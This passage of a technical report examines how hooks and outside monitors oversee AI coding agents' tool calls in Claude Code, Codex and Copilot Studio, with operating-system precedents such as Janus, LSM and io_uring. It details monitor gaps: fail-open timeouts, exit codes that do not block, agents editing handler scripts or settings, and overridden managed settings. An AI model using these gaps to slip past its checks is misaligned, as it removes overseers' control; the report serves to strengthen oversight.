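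Where this work is recorded depends on where the server runs. A local server is a process on the user's machine, so the operating system can record its files and connections. But if one process handles many calls, that record does not show which call led to which effect. For a remote server, the detailed record is in the operator's logs, if the operator keeps any. Wong and Chen note that tracing tools can record the client's side and the server's side of an MCP call without connecting them. Connecting the two records requires both sides to pass along a common identifier.

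Customers may also depend on labels written by whoever built an MCP server. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that Codex always asks for approval when an MCP tool is labeled destructive. This default is sensible if the labels are accurate, but customers cannot confirm a label from the arguments of a call.

Moving the monitor into the kernel of the agent's machine does not fully close this gap. In another test of ActPlane, on 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks, the monitor stopped 78 of the 106 tasks that had ended in unsafe behaviour without it. Zheng and colleagues report in *ActPlane* that the 28 misses included uploads and database changes inside a separate service. A suitable rule was in force in those cases, but the events the monitor received did not show the uploads or changes.

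### Tools that run on other companies' servers

As of May 2026, Codex had no hook for web search, and search results came by default from an index that OpenAI maintains, not from live pages. The customer's network records therefore would not show connections to the sites in the results. This may not matter to a customer who worries mainly about damage to files. It matters more to one who considers search queries confidential, because the queries leave the company and OpenAI has the fullest record of them.

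Sometimes the whole agent runs remotely. Codex cloud tasks run in containers that OpenAI manages, so security software on the developer's laptop has no processes to record. OpenAI describes a setup phase, which can use the network to install the project's dependencies, followed by an agent phase, which is offline unless the customer enables internet access. Installing dependencies can run code from outside the company, and a log of tool calls would not include this because it happens before the agent's first tool call.

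When a command changes records in an outside service, that service's audit log is often the best evidence of the change. A code-hosting site, for example, usually records which account changed which project, whatever software made the request. But the log seldom shows whether the change was made by an agent or by the person whose account the agent uses.

### Why reading the command in advance does not settle the matter

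Before a command runs, a handler can read its text and open any script named there. Even a careful reading of these may not reveal everything the command will do.

One obstacle to predicting what a command will do is that the command and the project's files do not contain all the relevant information. What `npm test` does also depends on the installed versions of the project's libraries, and perhaps on a setting that selects one database or another. Some programs download code and run it. *Tether* also points to ordinary shell features, which may fill in parts of a command only when it runs. A reader would have to know what state the machine, and sometimes other machines, will be in at that time.

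The other obstacle would remain even if the reader had every file and every input. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns what programs do rather than how they are written. If some programs have a given behavioral property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

The argument is short. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever contact the network. Take any program P that only calculates, and any input x. Now write a program Q that runs P on x and, once P has finished, contacts the network. Then

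Q contacts the network ⇔ P finishes on x.

We could also use the checker's answer about Q to determine whether P ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for all programs and inputs, so the checker cannot exist. The same construction shows that no such checker can exist for deleting a file or reading a secret.

The theorem rules out only a checker that always answers and is always right. A checker that sometimes answers "unknown" is still possible, and most programs in daily use may be easy to judge. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory, whereas a real computer has a finite number of states, though far too many to examine one by one.

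Running a command can answer the narrower question of what it does on this machine, with these inputs, in the next minute. *Tether* runs the command in a disposable copy of the file system and holds back any network requests. If the observed behaviour complies with the customer's policy, the system keeps the file changes and releases the requests; otherwise it discards both. The system can observe that a process read one file and wrote another, but it cannot always tell whether data passed between them, so it assumes that data did.

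### Refusing what the handler cannot analyse

The natural reply to Rice's theorem is that oversight does not require classifying every program. A handler can allow the commands it can classify as safe and refuse the rest. Codex has a mode that works roughly this way. It automatically runs only read operations known to be safe and asks a person about other commands.

Such a handler could allow many tool calls. Hong sorted calls by the most common command in each. Three programs that search for text, display files and find files accounted for 66% of calls in SWE-agent and 40% to 58% in AutoGen, LangGraph and MetaGPT. Some of these calls also ran other commands, so the share that a handler could safely classify is probably lower. Even a simple read can expose a secret, but the file's path is often in the command's text, where a handler can check it.

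The results are much less favourable when measured by time instead of by number of calls. In the Claude Code runs, tests took 73.3% of shell time with Haiku and 44.5% with GLM. Package installation took about another 10%, and short Python programs took 27% with GLM. With either model, roughly four fifths of shell time went to commands that exist to run other code. A handler that refuses these commands prevents the agent from checking its own work, but one that makes an exception for the test command in effect approves whatever the tests contain, including code the agent wrote minutes earlier. Referring each case to a person avoids this choice but brings back the problem of users who approve nearly every prompt.

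Two experiments give a rough idea of how often checks block legitimate work. In the ActPlane benchmark, the pattern-matching check wrongly stopped 28 of the 76 runs that obeyed the rules. Those runs were designed to come close to violations, so the rate should be lower in normal work. Tether blocked 74 of 1,590 ordinary runs on two coding benchmarks, or 4.7%. With its default settings, Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a second AI model reviews proposed actions, blocked 9.7% of the same runs. It also missed attacks inside scripts, where the command's text did not show what the script would do.

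Fifty of Tether's 74 blocks concerned changes to protected files that the task had not called for. Some customers would want to stop those changes anyway. Another 17 blocks followed broad searches that happened to open files marked as secret.

The 4.7% applies only to runs that *Tether* could trace from start to finish. It stops tracing when the main command ends and does not yet interpret database operations, so its stricter policy blocks background processes and database access or refers them to the user. That policy would have intervened in a further 36.3% of runs on one benchmark and 71.5% on the other. A customer whose agent only answers questions about a code base could accept the policy with little loss, since such work seldom needs background processes or a database, but it would be unacceptable to a team whose agent has to start a web application and test it against a database.

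## What happens when a hook fails or is turned off

A check can fail to give an answer because the handler's script crashes, its path contains a typo, or the server it consults is too slow. If the runtime then carries out the action anyway, the check fails open. If the runtime refuses the action, the check fails closed. Failing open keeps agents working during a fault but lets unchecked actions through, while failing closed stops work that may have been harmless.

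The table gives the default results for a check that runs before a tool call. It also covers Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents on top of Claude Code, and Copilot Studio, Microsoft's service for building custom agents.

| Check | What goes wrong | Default result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: script or web server as handler | Crash, wrong path, timeout or unreadable answer | Call continues |
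| Claude Code: MCP tool as handler | Tool reports an error, times out or has no connection | Call continues |
| Claude Code: MCP tool as handler | Claude Code cannot read the tool's answer | Call blocked |
| Agent SDK: function in the customer's program | Crash or invalid answer | Call continues |
| Agent SDK: function in the customer's program | Timeout | Call blocked |
| Codex (May 2026): `PreToolUse` script | Answer contains an unsupported field | Call continues |
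| Copilot Studio: outside monitor | Error, or no answer within one second | Call continues |

In Claude Code, "call continues" means that the call moves on to the ordinary permission checks, where a rule or a person may still stop it. But if the customer's settings approve such calls automatically, the hook was the last check.

### Claude Code

A script reports its result to Claude Code mainly through its exit code, the number a program returns when it ends. Anthropic uses 0 for success and 2 to block the action. Any other number is a "non-blocking error", which means the user gets a notice and the action goes ahead, unless the script also printed a valid decision to deny it. By Unix convention, 1 means failure, and many scripts return it when they crash or refuse an action. If a policy script refuses an action only by returning 1, Claude Code still lets the action go ahead.

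A mistyped path has the same effect on every call, because the script never starts. Anthropic advises customers to watch for the error notice the first time they use a policy hook. A script that hangs delays the agent until the time limit, which is 600 seconds by default for most events. Claude Code then cancels the script, discards its output and lets the call continue.

A web server used as a hook can block a call only by returning a success status with the denial in the response body. Claude Code treats any other status as a hook failure rather than a denial, even "403 Forbidden", which a developer might naturally choose for a refusal.

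Since v2.1.295, customers can set `onFailure` to "block" on a script or web-server handler. A crash, wrong path, timeout, server error or unreadable answer then blocks the call. The setting does not work for handlers that run in the background, and Anthropic does not offer it for MCP tools. Older clients presumably still let the call through when a hook fails, so a company that relies on the setting should require v2.1.295 or later, which its administrators can enforce centrally.

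`onFailure` cannot catch a failure that is reported as a success. Anthropic gives the example of a script that runs a policy check and then uploads usage figures. The exit code comes from the last line, so unless the script's author passes on the result of the check, a denial becomes a 0, which signals success. Similarly, in the Agent SDK, Anthropic's software cannot detect a failure if a function catches its own error and returns an empty answer.

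The default can also depend on other software on the computer. On Windows without Git Bash, some failed scripts block the call even if the customer never set `onFailure`. Once somebody installs Git for Windows and Claude Code finds Git Bash, the same hook fails open. Setting `onFailure` removes the difference.

Anthropic's own check, Auto Mode, handles failure differently. Its AI reviewer can run on Anthropic's server, and Anthropic says that if the server returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the action "rather than run it unreviewed". One possible reason is that permission checks usually still apply when a hook fails, while Auto Mode is often the final check. A customer who uses a hook as the final check has the same reason to make it fail closed.

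Handlers that only keep a log don't block calls, so when they fail, the only effect is missing records. A handler for the end of a session has 1.5 seconds to run by default, which may be too short to upload a long log. In non-interactive runs, Claude Code also kills any background handler that is still running when the session ends. Since v2.1.296, Claude Code's debug log has recorded how long each script triggered by a tool event ran and how it ended, including timeouts and failures to start. A customer who collects this log can count those failures.

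### Codex

Codex blocks a call if a `PreToolUse` script returns a valid denial or exits with code 2. But according to OpenAI's May 2026 documentation, Codex could read several responses that it did not yet support. If a script returned one of these, Codex marked the hook as failed, reported the error and went ahead with the call.

One of the unsupported answers was "ask", which in Claude Code refers the call to a person. A rule copied from Claude Code to require human approval for risky commands would therefore have let those commands continue in Codex. The script would have worked as intended, and only the error report would have shown that the rule had failed.

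The `PermissionRequest` event, by contrast, failed closed when an answer contained any of three fields that OpenAI had reserved for future use. The same kind of mistake could therefore stop an action at one event and let it through at another, so a customer has to test each event separately.

### One second in Copilot Studio

In September 2025, Microsoft released a preview of a feature that lets a customer connect an outside monitor to agents built in Copilot Studio. The monitor can be Microsoft Defender, another company's product or the customer's own software. Microsoft's specification for developers describes the exchange:

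1. The agent selects a tool. Copilot Studio sends the monitor the user's message, the tool and its proposed inputs. The request can also include recent chat messages and the results of earlier tools.
2. The monitor answers "allow" or "block". In Microsoft's example, the agent is about to e-mail a customer, and the monitor blocks the call because of an improper address in the blind-copy field.
3. If the monitor does not answer within 1,000 milliseconds, the agent behaves as though the answer were "allow" and uses the tool.

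The one-second limit has to cover the network round trip as well as the analysis. Microsoft disclosed in its launch announcement that the agent "assumes approval and continues" when no response arrives in time.

Microsoft's guide for administrators says that Copilot Studio still allows the agent to respond by default when the monitor returns an error or is too slow, but an administrator can now change the setting from "Allow the agent to respond" to "Block the query". A note later in the guide and the developer specification both still say that the agent is allowed to respond, without mentioning the choice. CrowdStrike's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector*, the documentation for one such outside monitor, supports the newer account. It says that after one second, Copilot Studio applies whichever behaviour the customer configured. Because Microsoft's documents conflict, a customer who chooses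 to block should confirm that the setting works in a test environment, using a monitor configured not to respond.

Even when the monitor answers in time, it may not be able to do what the customer wanted. Copilot Studio accepts only a decision on the whole call, so the monitor cannot remove a secret from the inputs and let the rest proceed. If a customer writes a rule in CrowdStrike's product to remove secrets, the product reports the match and allows the call unchanged.

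Microsoft says Copilot Studio writes an audit log of every interaction with the monitor. Comparing that log with the monitor's own records should show how often a call went ahead without a verdict.

### Why the average failure rate misleads

Consider a hypothetical company whose agents make 10,000 tool calls in a week, each with a check that must answer in time. If 0.5% of the checks time out, that is

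10,000 × 0.005 = 50 calls.

Fail-open lets 50 calls go ahead unchecked, while fail-closed stops 50 pieces of work, nearly all of them probably legitimate. How much each stop disrupts the user depends on the product. When a monitor blocks a call in Copilot Studio, the agent stops processing and tells the user that their message is blocked, so the user may lose the whole request.

The 0.5% rate is an average, so the rate for some kinds of call can be much higher even when the average seems low enough to accept. Suppose that 9,800 of the calls are short and 10 of their checks time out, about 0.1%. The other 200 calls are long, and 40 of their checks time out. The total is still 50, but 20% of the long calls go unchecked.

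Suppose ten of the week's calls are harmful. If timeouts affect them at the average rate, the expected number that go unchecked is 10 × 0.005 = 0.05. If all ten are long calls, the expected number is 10 × 0.2 = 2, forty times as many, even though the average rate is the same.

Timeouts are likely to cluster in this way because a check usually takes longer when it has more to examine. A request from Copilot Studio can grow as the conversation continues and the agent collects tool results, and a monitor that uses an AI model then needs more time to read it, but the limit stays at one second. A monitor also needs context most in long conversations with many tool results, since the reason for a harmful call may lie several steps back.

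Unusual inputs can cause crashes as well as delays. A script that works on ordinary file names may fail on one with an unexpected character, and retrying will not help because the same input produces the same failure. Inputs can also come from outside the company, in a web page or e-mail that the agent reads, so failures may not be accidental or unrelated to harmful actions.

Outages cause check failures to cluster in time. If the monitor's server is down for an hour, every check in that hour fails. All the agents then run without the check if the hooks fail open, or stop at once if the hooks fail closed.

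A customer should measure hook failures separately by tool, input length and time of day. It can then decide whether a failed hook should block an action or let it proceed, based on the harm the action could do. Claude Code sets this behaviour for each handler, so a company can block database changes when a hook fails but let searches continue. Copilot Studio sets it less precisely, for a whole environment, which is a group of agents and data that an administrator manages together. Frequent blocking also gives users a reason to turn the check off.

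### Who can change or disable a hook

In Claude Code, hooks can come from the user's settings, the project's files, plugins, skills, subagents and the administrator. Claude Code combines hooks from all these sources, so a project can add hooks but cannot remove the administrator's. One setting disables every hook, but the administrator's hooks still run if a user or project sets it. Hooks that a developer installs without an administrator lack this protection. Claude Code normally picks up edits to the settings files during a session, so a deleted hook can stop running before the session ends.

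Project files raise a second problem because a downloaded project may include hooks, and their handlers are programs that run with all the user's permissions. In an interactive session, Claude Code doesn't run hooks from settings files until the user says they trust the folder. Non-interactive runs treat the folder as trusted without asking, so a company that runs agents automatically on outside code should review the project's settings first.

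The agent may also be able to edit the files that control it. Claude Code therefore treats `.claude`, the folder that holds a project's settings, as a protected path. Depending on the permission mode, it may ask a person to approve a write there or send the write to Auto Mode's reviewer. A permission rule in the settings files cannot approve these writes in advance. One mode skips all permission prompts, including, Anthropic says, those for writes to `.claude`. Administrators can disable that mode.

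A sandbox gives stronger protection because it also limits child processes. By default, Anthropic's sandbox runtime denies writes to several configuration paths in the project, including the folders for custom commands and subagents. The customer also has to protect the handler's script, because a hook definition only names it. If the script is in an ordinary project folder, the agent may be able to edit it without touching any settings. The script is safest in a folder that the agent's account cannot write to.

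Claude Code's `ConfigChange` event fires when a settings file changes during a session, and its handler can stop the change from taking effect in that session. The edited file remains on disk, so a later session may load it. The event does not fire for most settings that the administrator delivers from a server or through the operating system.

### Centrally managed hooks

An administrator can deliver settings to every developer's computer, and both Claude Code and Codex give these priority over the developer's own. Each product also has an option to run only managed hooks, which blocks hooks from projects and users. Claude Code still allows hooks from plugins that the administrator requires.

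The strength of this protection depends on how the company delivers the settings. If the company manages the computer, the operating system can stop ordinary users from editing the settings file. Anthropic notes that a developer with administrator rights can still edit it, so management software can restore the file on a schedule. Settings that Claude Code downloads from Anthropic's server offer weaker protection. Anthropic calls them "a client-side control, not a security boundary" and warns that users of unmanaged devices can bypass them without administrator rights.

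Settings can also fail to download. Anthropic can require an organisation's settings before a session starts, but by default Claude Code uses its last saved copy if the download fails. On a computer that has never had a copy, it runs without them. An administrator can make Claude Code exit instead, but developers then can't start it during an outage of the settings server. In an interactive session, Claude Code also asks the user to approve new hooks and exits if the user rejects them.

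One set of managed settings can stop the hooks in another from loading. By default, Claude Code uses the highest-ranked source that contains any policy setting and ignores most of what the others contain. Suppose a company puts its hooks in a file on each laptop, and another team later sets a default model in Anthropic's web console. The console ranks higher, so the hooks in the file no longer load. Claude Code shows no warning, although in recent versions its status command lists the source it skipped. Administrators can configure Claude Code to combine the sources.

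Claude Code refuses to start if the managed settings file is not valid JSON, the text format it expects. But it starts without the policy if the operating system denies it permission to read the file and no other managed source supplies a policy. For many restrictive settings, it treats an unreadable value as the strictest one. It makes an exception for the setting that disables all hooks, because the strictest value would also turn off the administrator's own hooks.

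In the May 2026 version of Codex, defining a managed hook did not guarantee that it ran. Users could turn off the hooks feature on their own computers, so OpenAI told administrators to lock the feature on as well. Codex also did not distribute the scripts that managed hooks call. Companies using Codex had to install and update the scripts separately, so a computer could have the right policy but a missing or outdated script.

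### Trust tied to a hash

Codex requires the user to review and trust the definition of each hook that no administrator manages. It then stores a hash, a short value calculated from the definition's contents. If the definition changes, the hash no longer matches, and Codex skips the hook until the user reviews it again. Plugin hooks go through the same review, so installing a plugin does not by itself start its hooks.

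This protects the user from running a hook that someone else has added or altered. The drawback for oversight is that a changed hook stops working until somebody approves the new version. Codex prints a warning at startup, but a team that updates a policy hook could lose the check on every computer where a developer ignores the warning. OpenAI also provides a launch option that skips the review, intended for automated runs where the company has already vetted the hooks.

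The hash covers the hook's definition, which contains the command that starts the script, but apparently not the script itself. An edit to the script would therefore leave the hash unchanged. A company can prevent such edits with file permissions, or detect them by regularly checking the scripts against its own hashes.

### What these protections leave to the vendor

Central management and hashes protect the instructions given to the runtime, but the runtime still has to read them, fire the event, start the handler, wait for its response and follow it. Locking the settings file does not make the runtime itself tamper-proof, which Anderson's standard requires. Managed settings also apply only to the vendor's own product. Anthropic points out that a developer who calls its models from another tool is not covered by Claude Code's settings.

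Copilot Studio avoids some of these problems because Microsoft runs the service. A developer cannot bypass the monitor by editing a file on a laptop, and only someone with the Power Platform Administrator role can configure the connection. That person can also disconnect the monitor with a single setting. The customer depends on Microsoft to send each call to the monitor and follow its answer, and cannot check this by watching the agent's processes because they run on Microsoft's servers.

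## What operating systems show about complete inspection

Operating system developers have worked on complete mediation for more than fifty years. They have an advantage over designers of agent hooks because every system call passes through code they control. They still have to find every place in that code that needs a check and show that they have missed none.

### Monitors at the system-call boundary

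The easiest place for a check is inside the watched program. On most Unix systems, programs make system calls through small wrapper functions in a shared library, and some early researchers replaced that library with one whose wrappers checked each call first. *User Level Infrastructure for System Call Interposition* (Jain and Sekar, 2000) describes this approach as easy and very efficient but unsuitable for security, because a program can make a system call without using the wrapper. The check has to be where the program cannot bypass it, such as the point where a call enters the kernel.

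Janus, a sandboxing tool, put its check there. MIT's *6.1810 2025 Lecture 7* (2025) gives the example that motivated it, a web browser that passes a downloaded document to a viewer program. A PostScript file could make the viewer read and write other files and start new processes. Janus's developers wanted to let the viewer run but limit what it could access.

By 2003 Janus had two parts, a small module in the kernel and a policy program outside it. A request to open a file went through these steps:

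1. The kernel module intercepted the system call, put the calling process to sleep and notified the policy program.
2. The policy program asked the module for the details of the call and compared them with the user's policy.
3. If the policy allowed the call, the kernel carried it out. Otherwise the process received an error.

Janus applied the same policy to child processes, so it checked the sensitive system calls of the whole process tree. A `PreToolUse` hook follows a similar sequence but runs once per tool call.

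*Traps and Pitfalls* (Garfinkel, 2003) describes the mistakes the team made while rebuilding Janus several times. In one case, the policy let a web server listen on a network port using the TCP protocol but not UDP. Janus recorded the protocol of each socket (the program's end of a connection) when the program created it, and relied on that record later. The team had overlooked a system call that can make the same identifier refer to a different socket, so the record could be wrong. Experienced Unix programmers had written the code and several other people had looked it over, but nobody noticed the mistake until a rewrite several years later.

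The team fixed it by getting the protocol from the kernel each time. Garfinkel concludes that a monitor should avoid keeping its own copy of the system's state or reimplementing the system's code, because the monitor's version can diverge from the system's. Janus had also made mistakes when resolving paths to files. Using the kernel's own code for this made the policy program several hundred lines shorter.

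### Indirect paths to a resource

Most monitors guard the obvious system calls for opening, renaming and deleting files. Garfinkel calls these direct paths and warns that a program can often reach the same resource indirectly. The examples are of several kinds:

- *Side effects.* A program that may not open any file can still create one by crashing, if the system saves a copy of the program's memory to disk.
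- *Cooperation.* One process can pass an open file to another, which then needs no permission of its own. If one process may read a secret and the other may use the network, each can obey its policy while the two together leak the secret.
- *Helpers.* A background service with wider access may fetch information for a program that could not read it directly.

Garfinkel advises developers to identify every way a process can affect a resource, alone or with other processes, but offers no procedure for confirming that the list is complete. The team found its own omissions through experience. OpenAI describes the same problem in an agent when it warns that Codex can often do equivalent work through another supported tool.

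### The gap between check and use

A monitor can guard the right call and still approve the wrong action if something changes before the call runs. Programmers call this a time-of-check/time-of-use error. In Janus it took this form:

1. The monitor approved an operation whose meaning depended on something other processes could change.
2. Another process changed it.
3. The kernel carried out the operation, which now did something the monitor had not approved.

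File names were a common cause. A path can lead through a symbolic link, an entry in the file system that redirects to another file. If someone redirects the link after the check, the kernel opens a different file from the one the monitor examined. Garfinkel considers three rules that forbid or restrict links, and each fails because it leaves another way to change where a path leads. Forbidding selected calls does not seem to solve the problem in general.

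The team found a more reliable solution for changes to a call's inputs. The kernel module first copied a file name into memory that ordinary programs could not alter. The policy program then examined that copy, and the kernel used the same one. The copying code made up about a quarter of the module, which had fewer than 2,000 lines. Janus did not support programs with several threads (parallel streams of work that share memory) because they raised further problems that the team had not solved. Garfinkel knew of no similar tool that handled such programs securely.

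Blocking a system call can also do harm. Some programs start with high privileges and give them up through a system call, but never check whether the call worked. If a monitor blocks that call, the program keeps running with more privileges than its author intended. The team found this flaw in several common FreeBSD programs. For such calls, Garfinkel recommends stopping the whole program instead of returning an error.

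Tools that only observe have a harder task in some respects. A sandbox can refuse any call that would make later calls hard to interpret, and it can pause a program while the sandbox catches up. An intrusion detector that only watches, or a hook handler that only writes a log, has to interpret whatever happens as fast as it happens.

These errors have persisted in newer tools. Dileo's *Some Musings on Common (eBPF) Linux Tracing Bugs* (2021) describes an insecure coding pattern that came up often during several years of auditing Linux monitoring software. *Clair Obscur*, by Gómez Moreno, Moutafis and Dionysiou, was still addressing the pitfalls of system-call interposition in 2025.

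### Hooks beside the operation

The Linux Security Modules (LSM) framework puts hooks deeper in the kernel, next to the operations they protect. A security module such as SELinux or AppArmor supplies the rules, and the kernel calls it at each hook. For example, when a program tries to change its reading position in a file, the kernel finds its internal record of the file, passes that record to the hook, and changes the position only if the hook allows it. Because the hook checks the same record the kernel will use, redirecting the file name between the check and the operation doesn't change which file is affected.

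The drawback is that developers placed the LSM hooks by hand throughout the kernel's code. Edwards, Jaeger and Zhang (2002), in *Runtime Verification of Authorization Hook Placement for the Linux Security Modules Framework*, consider this design faster and more secure than checks at the system-call boundary, but harder to verify. A reviewer has to examine every route to every sensitive operation instead of a single entry point.

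To do this, the same team first ran programs and recorded which operations took place without the expected check. This found some errors, but only on routes that the test programs used. The team then turned to static analysis, which examines source code without running it and so can cover routes that no test exercises.

In *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement*, Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger (2002) set out to verify complete mediation for twelve types of kernel data, including files, processes, sockets and shared memory. They defined mediation as complete if a hook had checked each object of these types before the kernel performed any sensitive operation on it.

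Their tool, CQUAL, attaches labels to the variables in a program. The analysis used two labels and three rules:

- An object starts as *unchecked*.
- A hook's approval produces a *checked* version of the object.
- A function that performs a sensitive operation accepts only a *checked* object.

In the notation of programming languages, checked is a subtype of unchecked. For any type of data T,

checked T ≤ unchecked T,

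so a checked object can go wherever an unchecked one can, but not the reverse. CQUAL follows each object through chains of function calls. If an unchecked object reaches a function that requires a checked one, the tool reports a type error, which may mean that a hook is missing.

Some operations need more than one check. To delete a file, for instance, a program needs permission to search the folder, write to it and delete the file. The method can represent this with a separate label for each combination of checks. But the list of required checks came from the earlier runtime tests, so it could be incomplete.

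### What the analysis found

Zhang and colleagues analyzed four parts of Linux 2.4.9 with the LSM hooks as they stood on 4 September 2001. CQUAL reported 524 errors. Many involved functions that need no permission check because they only initialize an object or count how many times the kernel is using it. The researchers identified these functions by hand and ran the analysis again.

| Part of the kernel | Errors at first | After excluding harmless functions |
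|---|---|---|
| File system | 73 | 37 |
| Memory management | 18 | 14 |
| Networking | 431 | 73 |
| Communication between processes | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 524 | 126 |

Most of the reports were false alarms. Those that deserved attention fell into three groups.

In the first group, the kernel checked one variable and used another. The clearest example was a check-to-use gap in the kernel's own handling of file locks, which a program can use to keep others from changing a file. The kernel looked up the file from a number that the program supplied, checked permission, and later looked up the file again from the same number. If the number referred to a different file by then, the program could lock a file that the kernel had not checked. The researchers sent a patch to the LSM developers, and later kernel releases included it.

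Another group contained operations with no check at the time of use. A program that had mapped a file into its memory could keep reading it there even after the file's permissions changed. The LSM developers replied that checking every read was optional and did not apply to mapped files. They documented the exception, so customers who expected a check on every read could now find out about it, though they would still regard it as a gap.

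The remaining group involved work that the kernel starts itself. When a program crashes and the kernel saves its memory to a file, a hook checks the file's creation but not the writes that follow.

Zhang and colleagues were surprised to find only "a couple of" exploitable errors, which suggests the developers had placed the hooks fairly well by hand. Even so, ordinary testing would probably have missed the file-lock error, because normal programs do not change what a file number refers to halfway through a request.

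The analysis did not prove that the hooks were complete. It covered four parts of the kernel and left out global variables, which made up less than 2% of the objects of interest. CQUAL could also sometimes wrongly treat part of a data structure as checked. Later work on MINIX 3 used a version of CQUAL that tracks the order of statements. It found one check-to-use error, which was not exploitable. It also showed that some of the tool's convenience features encouraged analysts to leave out information, which made the tool miss errors it could otherwise have caught.

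The main practical benefit was that the team could repeat the analysis to check the hooks after the kernel changed, whereas the results of a manual review would have gone out of date. On a computer of the time, preparing the code took about half an hour and the analysis another ten minutes. The team ran it again on Linux 2.4.18 with little manual work beyond sorting out false alarms.

LSM hooks are also only some of the kernel's permission checks. Linux has another system, called capabilities, which divides the administrator's powers into smaller units, as Zhou, Shen and colleagues describe in their later static analysis of Linux permission checks. Developers often disagree about which operations are sensitive enough to need a check, and a tool can find a missing hook only after somebody has listed the operation as needing one.

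seL4, a kernel of roughly 10,000 lines, comes closest to a positive answer. Its developers wrote a computer-checked proof that it enforces its access rules. The proof relies on assumptions about the hardware and does not cover the programs that run on top of the kernel. The proof was feasible largely because seL4 is so small, which was Anderson's third requirement, whereas Linux has tens of millions of lines.

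### How io_uring arrived before its checks

In 2019 Linux added io_uring, another way for programs to request operations from the kernel. A program writes requests to a queue in memory that it shares with the kernel, and the kernel carries them out and puts the results in a second queue. The program does not need a separate system call for each request, which saves time when it reads and writes a lot of data. However, io_uring affected three existing kinds of check in different ways.

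| Check | Where it applies | Effect of io_uring | Main repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSM hooks | Inside the kernel, beside the operation | Ordinary operations still reached the hooks; some new features had none | November 2021 and August 2022 |
| Audit log | System calls | Operations from the queue were not system calls and lacked proper audit records | November 2021 |
| seccomp, a filter that container software uses | The number and arguments of each system call | The filter could not examine requests in the queue | February 2026 |

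LSM hooks were the least affected. A developer quoted in Schaufler's reply in *audit,io_uring,io-wq* (2021) pointed out that opening a file or sending data through io_uring used the same internal functions as the matching system call, and so reached the same hooks. Hooks were missing mainly for features with no close equivalent in the older system calls, such as performing an operation with different credentials.

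Moore, who maintains security code in the kernel, posted a first set of changes in May 2021, titled *Add LSM access controls and auditing to io_uring*. The developers then disagreed about how much to audit. In *audit,io_uring,io-wq* (2021), Axboe, the maintainer of io_uring, worried about the overhead, since io_uring sometimes handled millions of operations per second on each processor core. Axboe wanted to record operations such as opening, creating and deleting files, but called auditing normal reads and writes "utter noise". An older Linux interface for similar work had never had audit records.

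The argument against this was that developers would be more likely to add a new type of operation without auditing if they had to turn it on for each type. Schaufler, who maintains a security module called Smack, agreed that auditing had to be fast but thought the slowdown would have been easier to deal with during the original design. "Instead it all has to be retrofit," Schaufler wrote.

The version that Moore posted in September 2021 audits io_uring operations by default, so a new operation is audited even if its developer forgets about auditing. Developers can exempt individual types of operation, but Moore warned them to take great care not to exempt any that were relevant to security. OpenAI made the same kind of change in May 2026, when it made hooks the default for new Codex tools.

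On 1 November 2021, Moore sent the finished changes to Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development. Moore explained in the request, *SELinux patches for v5.16*, that the kernel had lacked both proper auditing for io_uring and hooks for its more unusual features. Torvalds at first refused, seeing no sign that Moore had consulted the io_uring developers. About three hours later, Torvalds acknowledged missing a sentence in the request about their involvement, and the changes entered the kernel the same day. By then io_uring had been part of Linux for more than two years.

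Another gap appeared in 2022, when io_uring gained a way to pass commands directly to device drivers without an LSM hook. That July, in a comment under LWN's *Security requirements for new kernel features* (2022), Schaufler compared the feature to an older interface that had caused similar trouble and complained that the community had already had a chance to learn from it. In August, Chamberlain's patch in *lsm, io_uring* added a hook that let security modules at least reject these commands.

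A hook also has no effect unless a security module uses it. *AppArmor io_uring* (Choi, March 2026) reported that AppArmor used two of the three io_uring hooks, while SELinux had used all three since 2022. The kernel's developers had provided the third hook, but customers who relied on AppArmor did not get the check.

Whether a gap in a tool's coverage counts as a bypass depends on what the tool is supposed to cover, as a June 2026 discussion about Landlock, a module that lets programs sandbox themselves, shows. Noack (2026), in *Landlock*, described a report that a program could request one operation through two interfaces, and that Landlock could block it through only one of them. Salaün, replying to the report, said that Landlock had no io_uring hooks because it did not need them. Landlock restricts a sandboxed program's new access to resources, and Salaün argued that some of the supposed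 bypasses involved access the program had received from outside the sandbox. Noack replied that this report concerned a different problem. Both wanted clearer documentation of what Landlock protects against.

The gap in seccomp lasted longest, although people had noticed it early. In LWN's *Operations restrictions for io_uring* (July 2020), a reader noted that Docker had allowed io_uring in its default profile the year before, without much discussion. This did not weaken the policy at the time, because the profile already permitted every operation that io_uring offered. The reader warned that this might change as io_uring gained features, which means that a filter could lose coverage without anyone editing it.

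In January 2026, Axboe called this "a gap we have that needs closing" in *Per-task io_uring opcode restrictions* (2026). Until then, container software that needed to filter io_uring operations had to disable io_uring completely. In February, Axboe submitted *io_uring cBPF filter support* (2026), which added filters for the operations themselves. Child processes inherit the filters, and a program can add limits but cannot relax existing ones. According to Leemhuis, the change went into Linux 7.0.

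The new filters run after the kernel has copied a request's data into its own memory, so the program cannot alter the data after the filter checks it and before the kernel uses it. Janus had solved this problem the same way by 2003.

### What Windows reports

Security products for Windows usually combine several inspection interfaces. They depend on the interfaces Microsoft provides because PatchGuard, a protection in 64-bit Windows, prevents them from modifying the kernel to add their own.

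Event Tracing for Windows (ETW) is a general logging system. Windows components and other programs publish events, such as a process starting or a network connection opening, and monitoring software subscribes to the ones it needs. The developers of each component or program decide which events it publishes. ETW only reports events, so a subscriber cannot use it to block an action. ETW can also lose events when they arrive faster than it can store or deliver them.

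Kernel callbacks are functions that a security product's driver registers with the Windows kernel. The kernel calls them when, for example, a process starts or ends, a thread starts, or a process loads a program file into memory. The driver can refuse to let a new process start, but for new threads and loaded files it only receives a notification. Separate interfaces let drivers inspect and block file operations, network traffic and changes to the registry, the database where Windows keeps its settings. A product therefore has to register for each kind of event, and it can block only some of them.

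The Antimalware Scan Interface (AMSI) most resembles an agent hook. An application passes content to the installed antivirus program and asks for a verdict before using it. PowerShell, for instance, submits the text of scripts it is about to run. This lets the antivirus program examine a script that exists only in memory, which a disk scan would miss. But AMSI covers only the applications whose developers added the request, and the application has to act on the verdict. Like a `PreToolUse` handler, the antivirus program receives the text of a script, not a list of what the script will do.

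### Apple's two kinds of event

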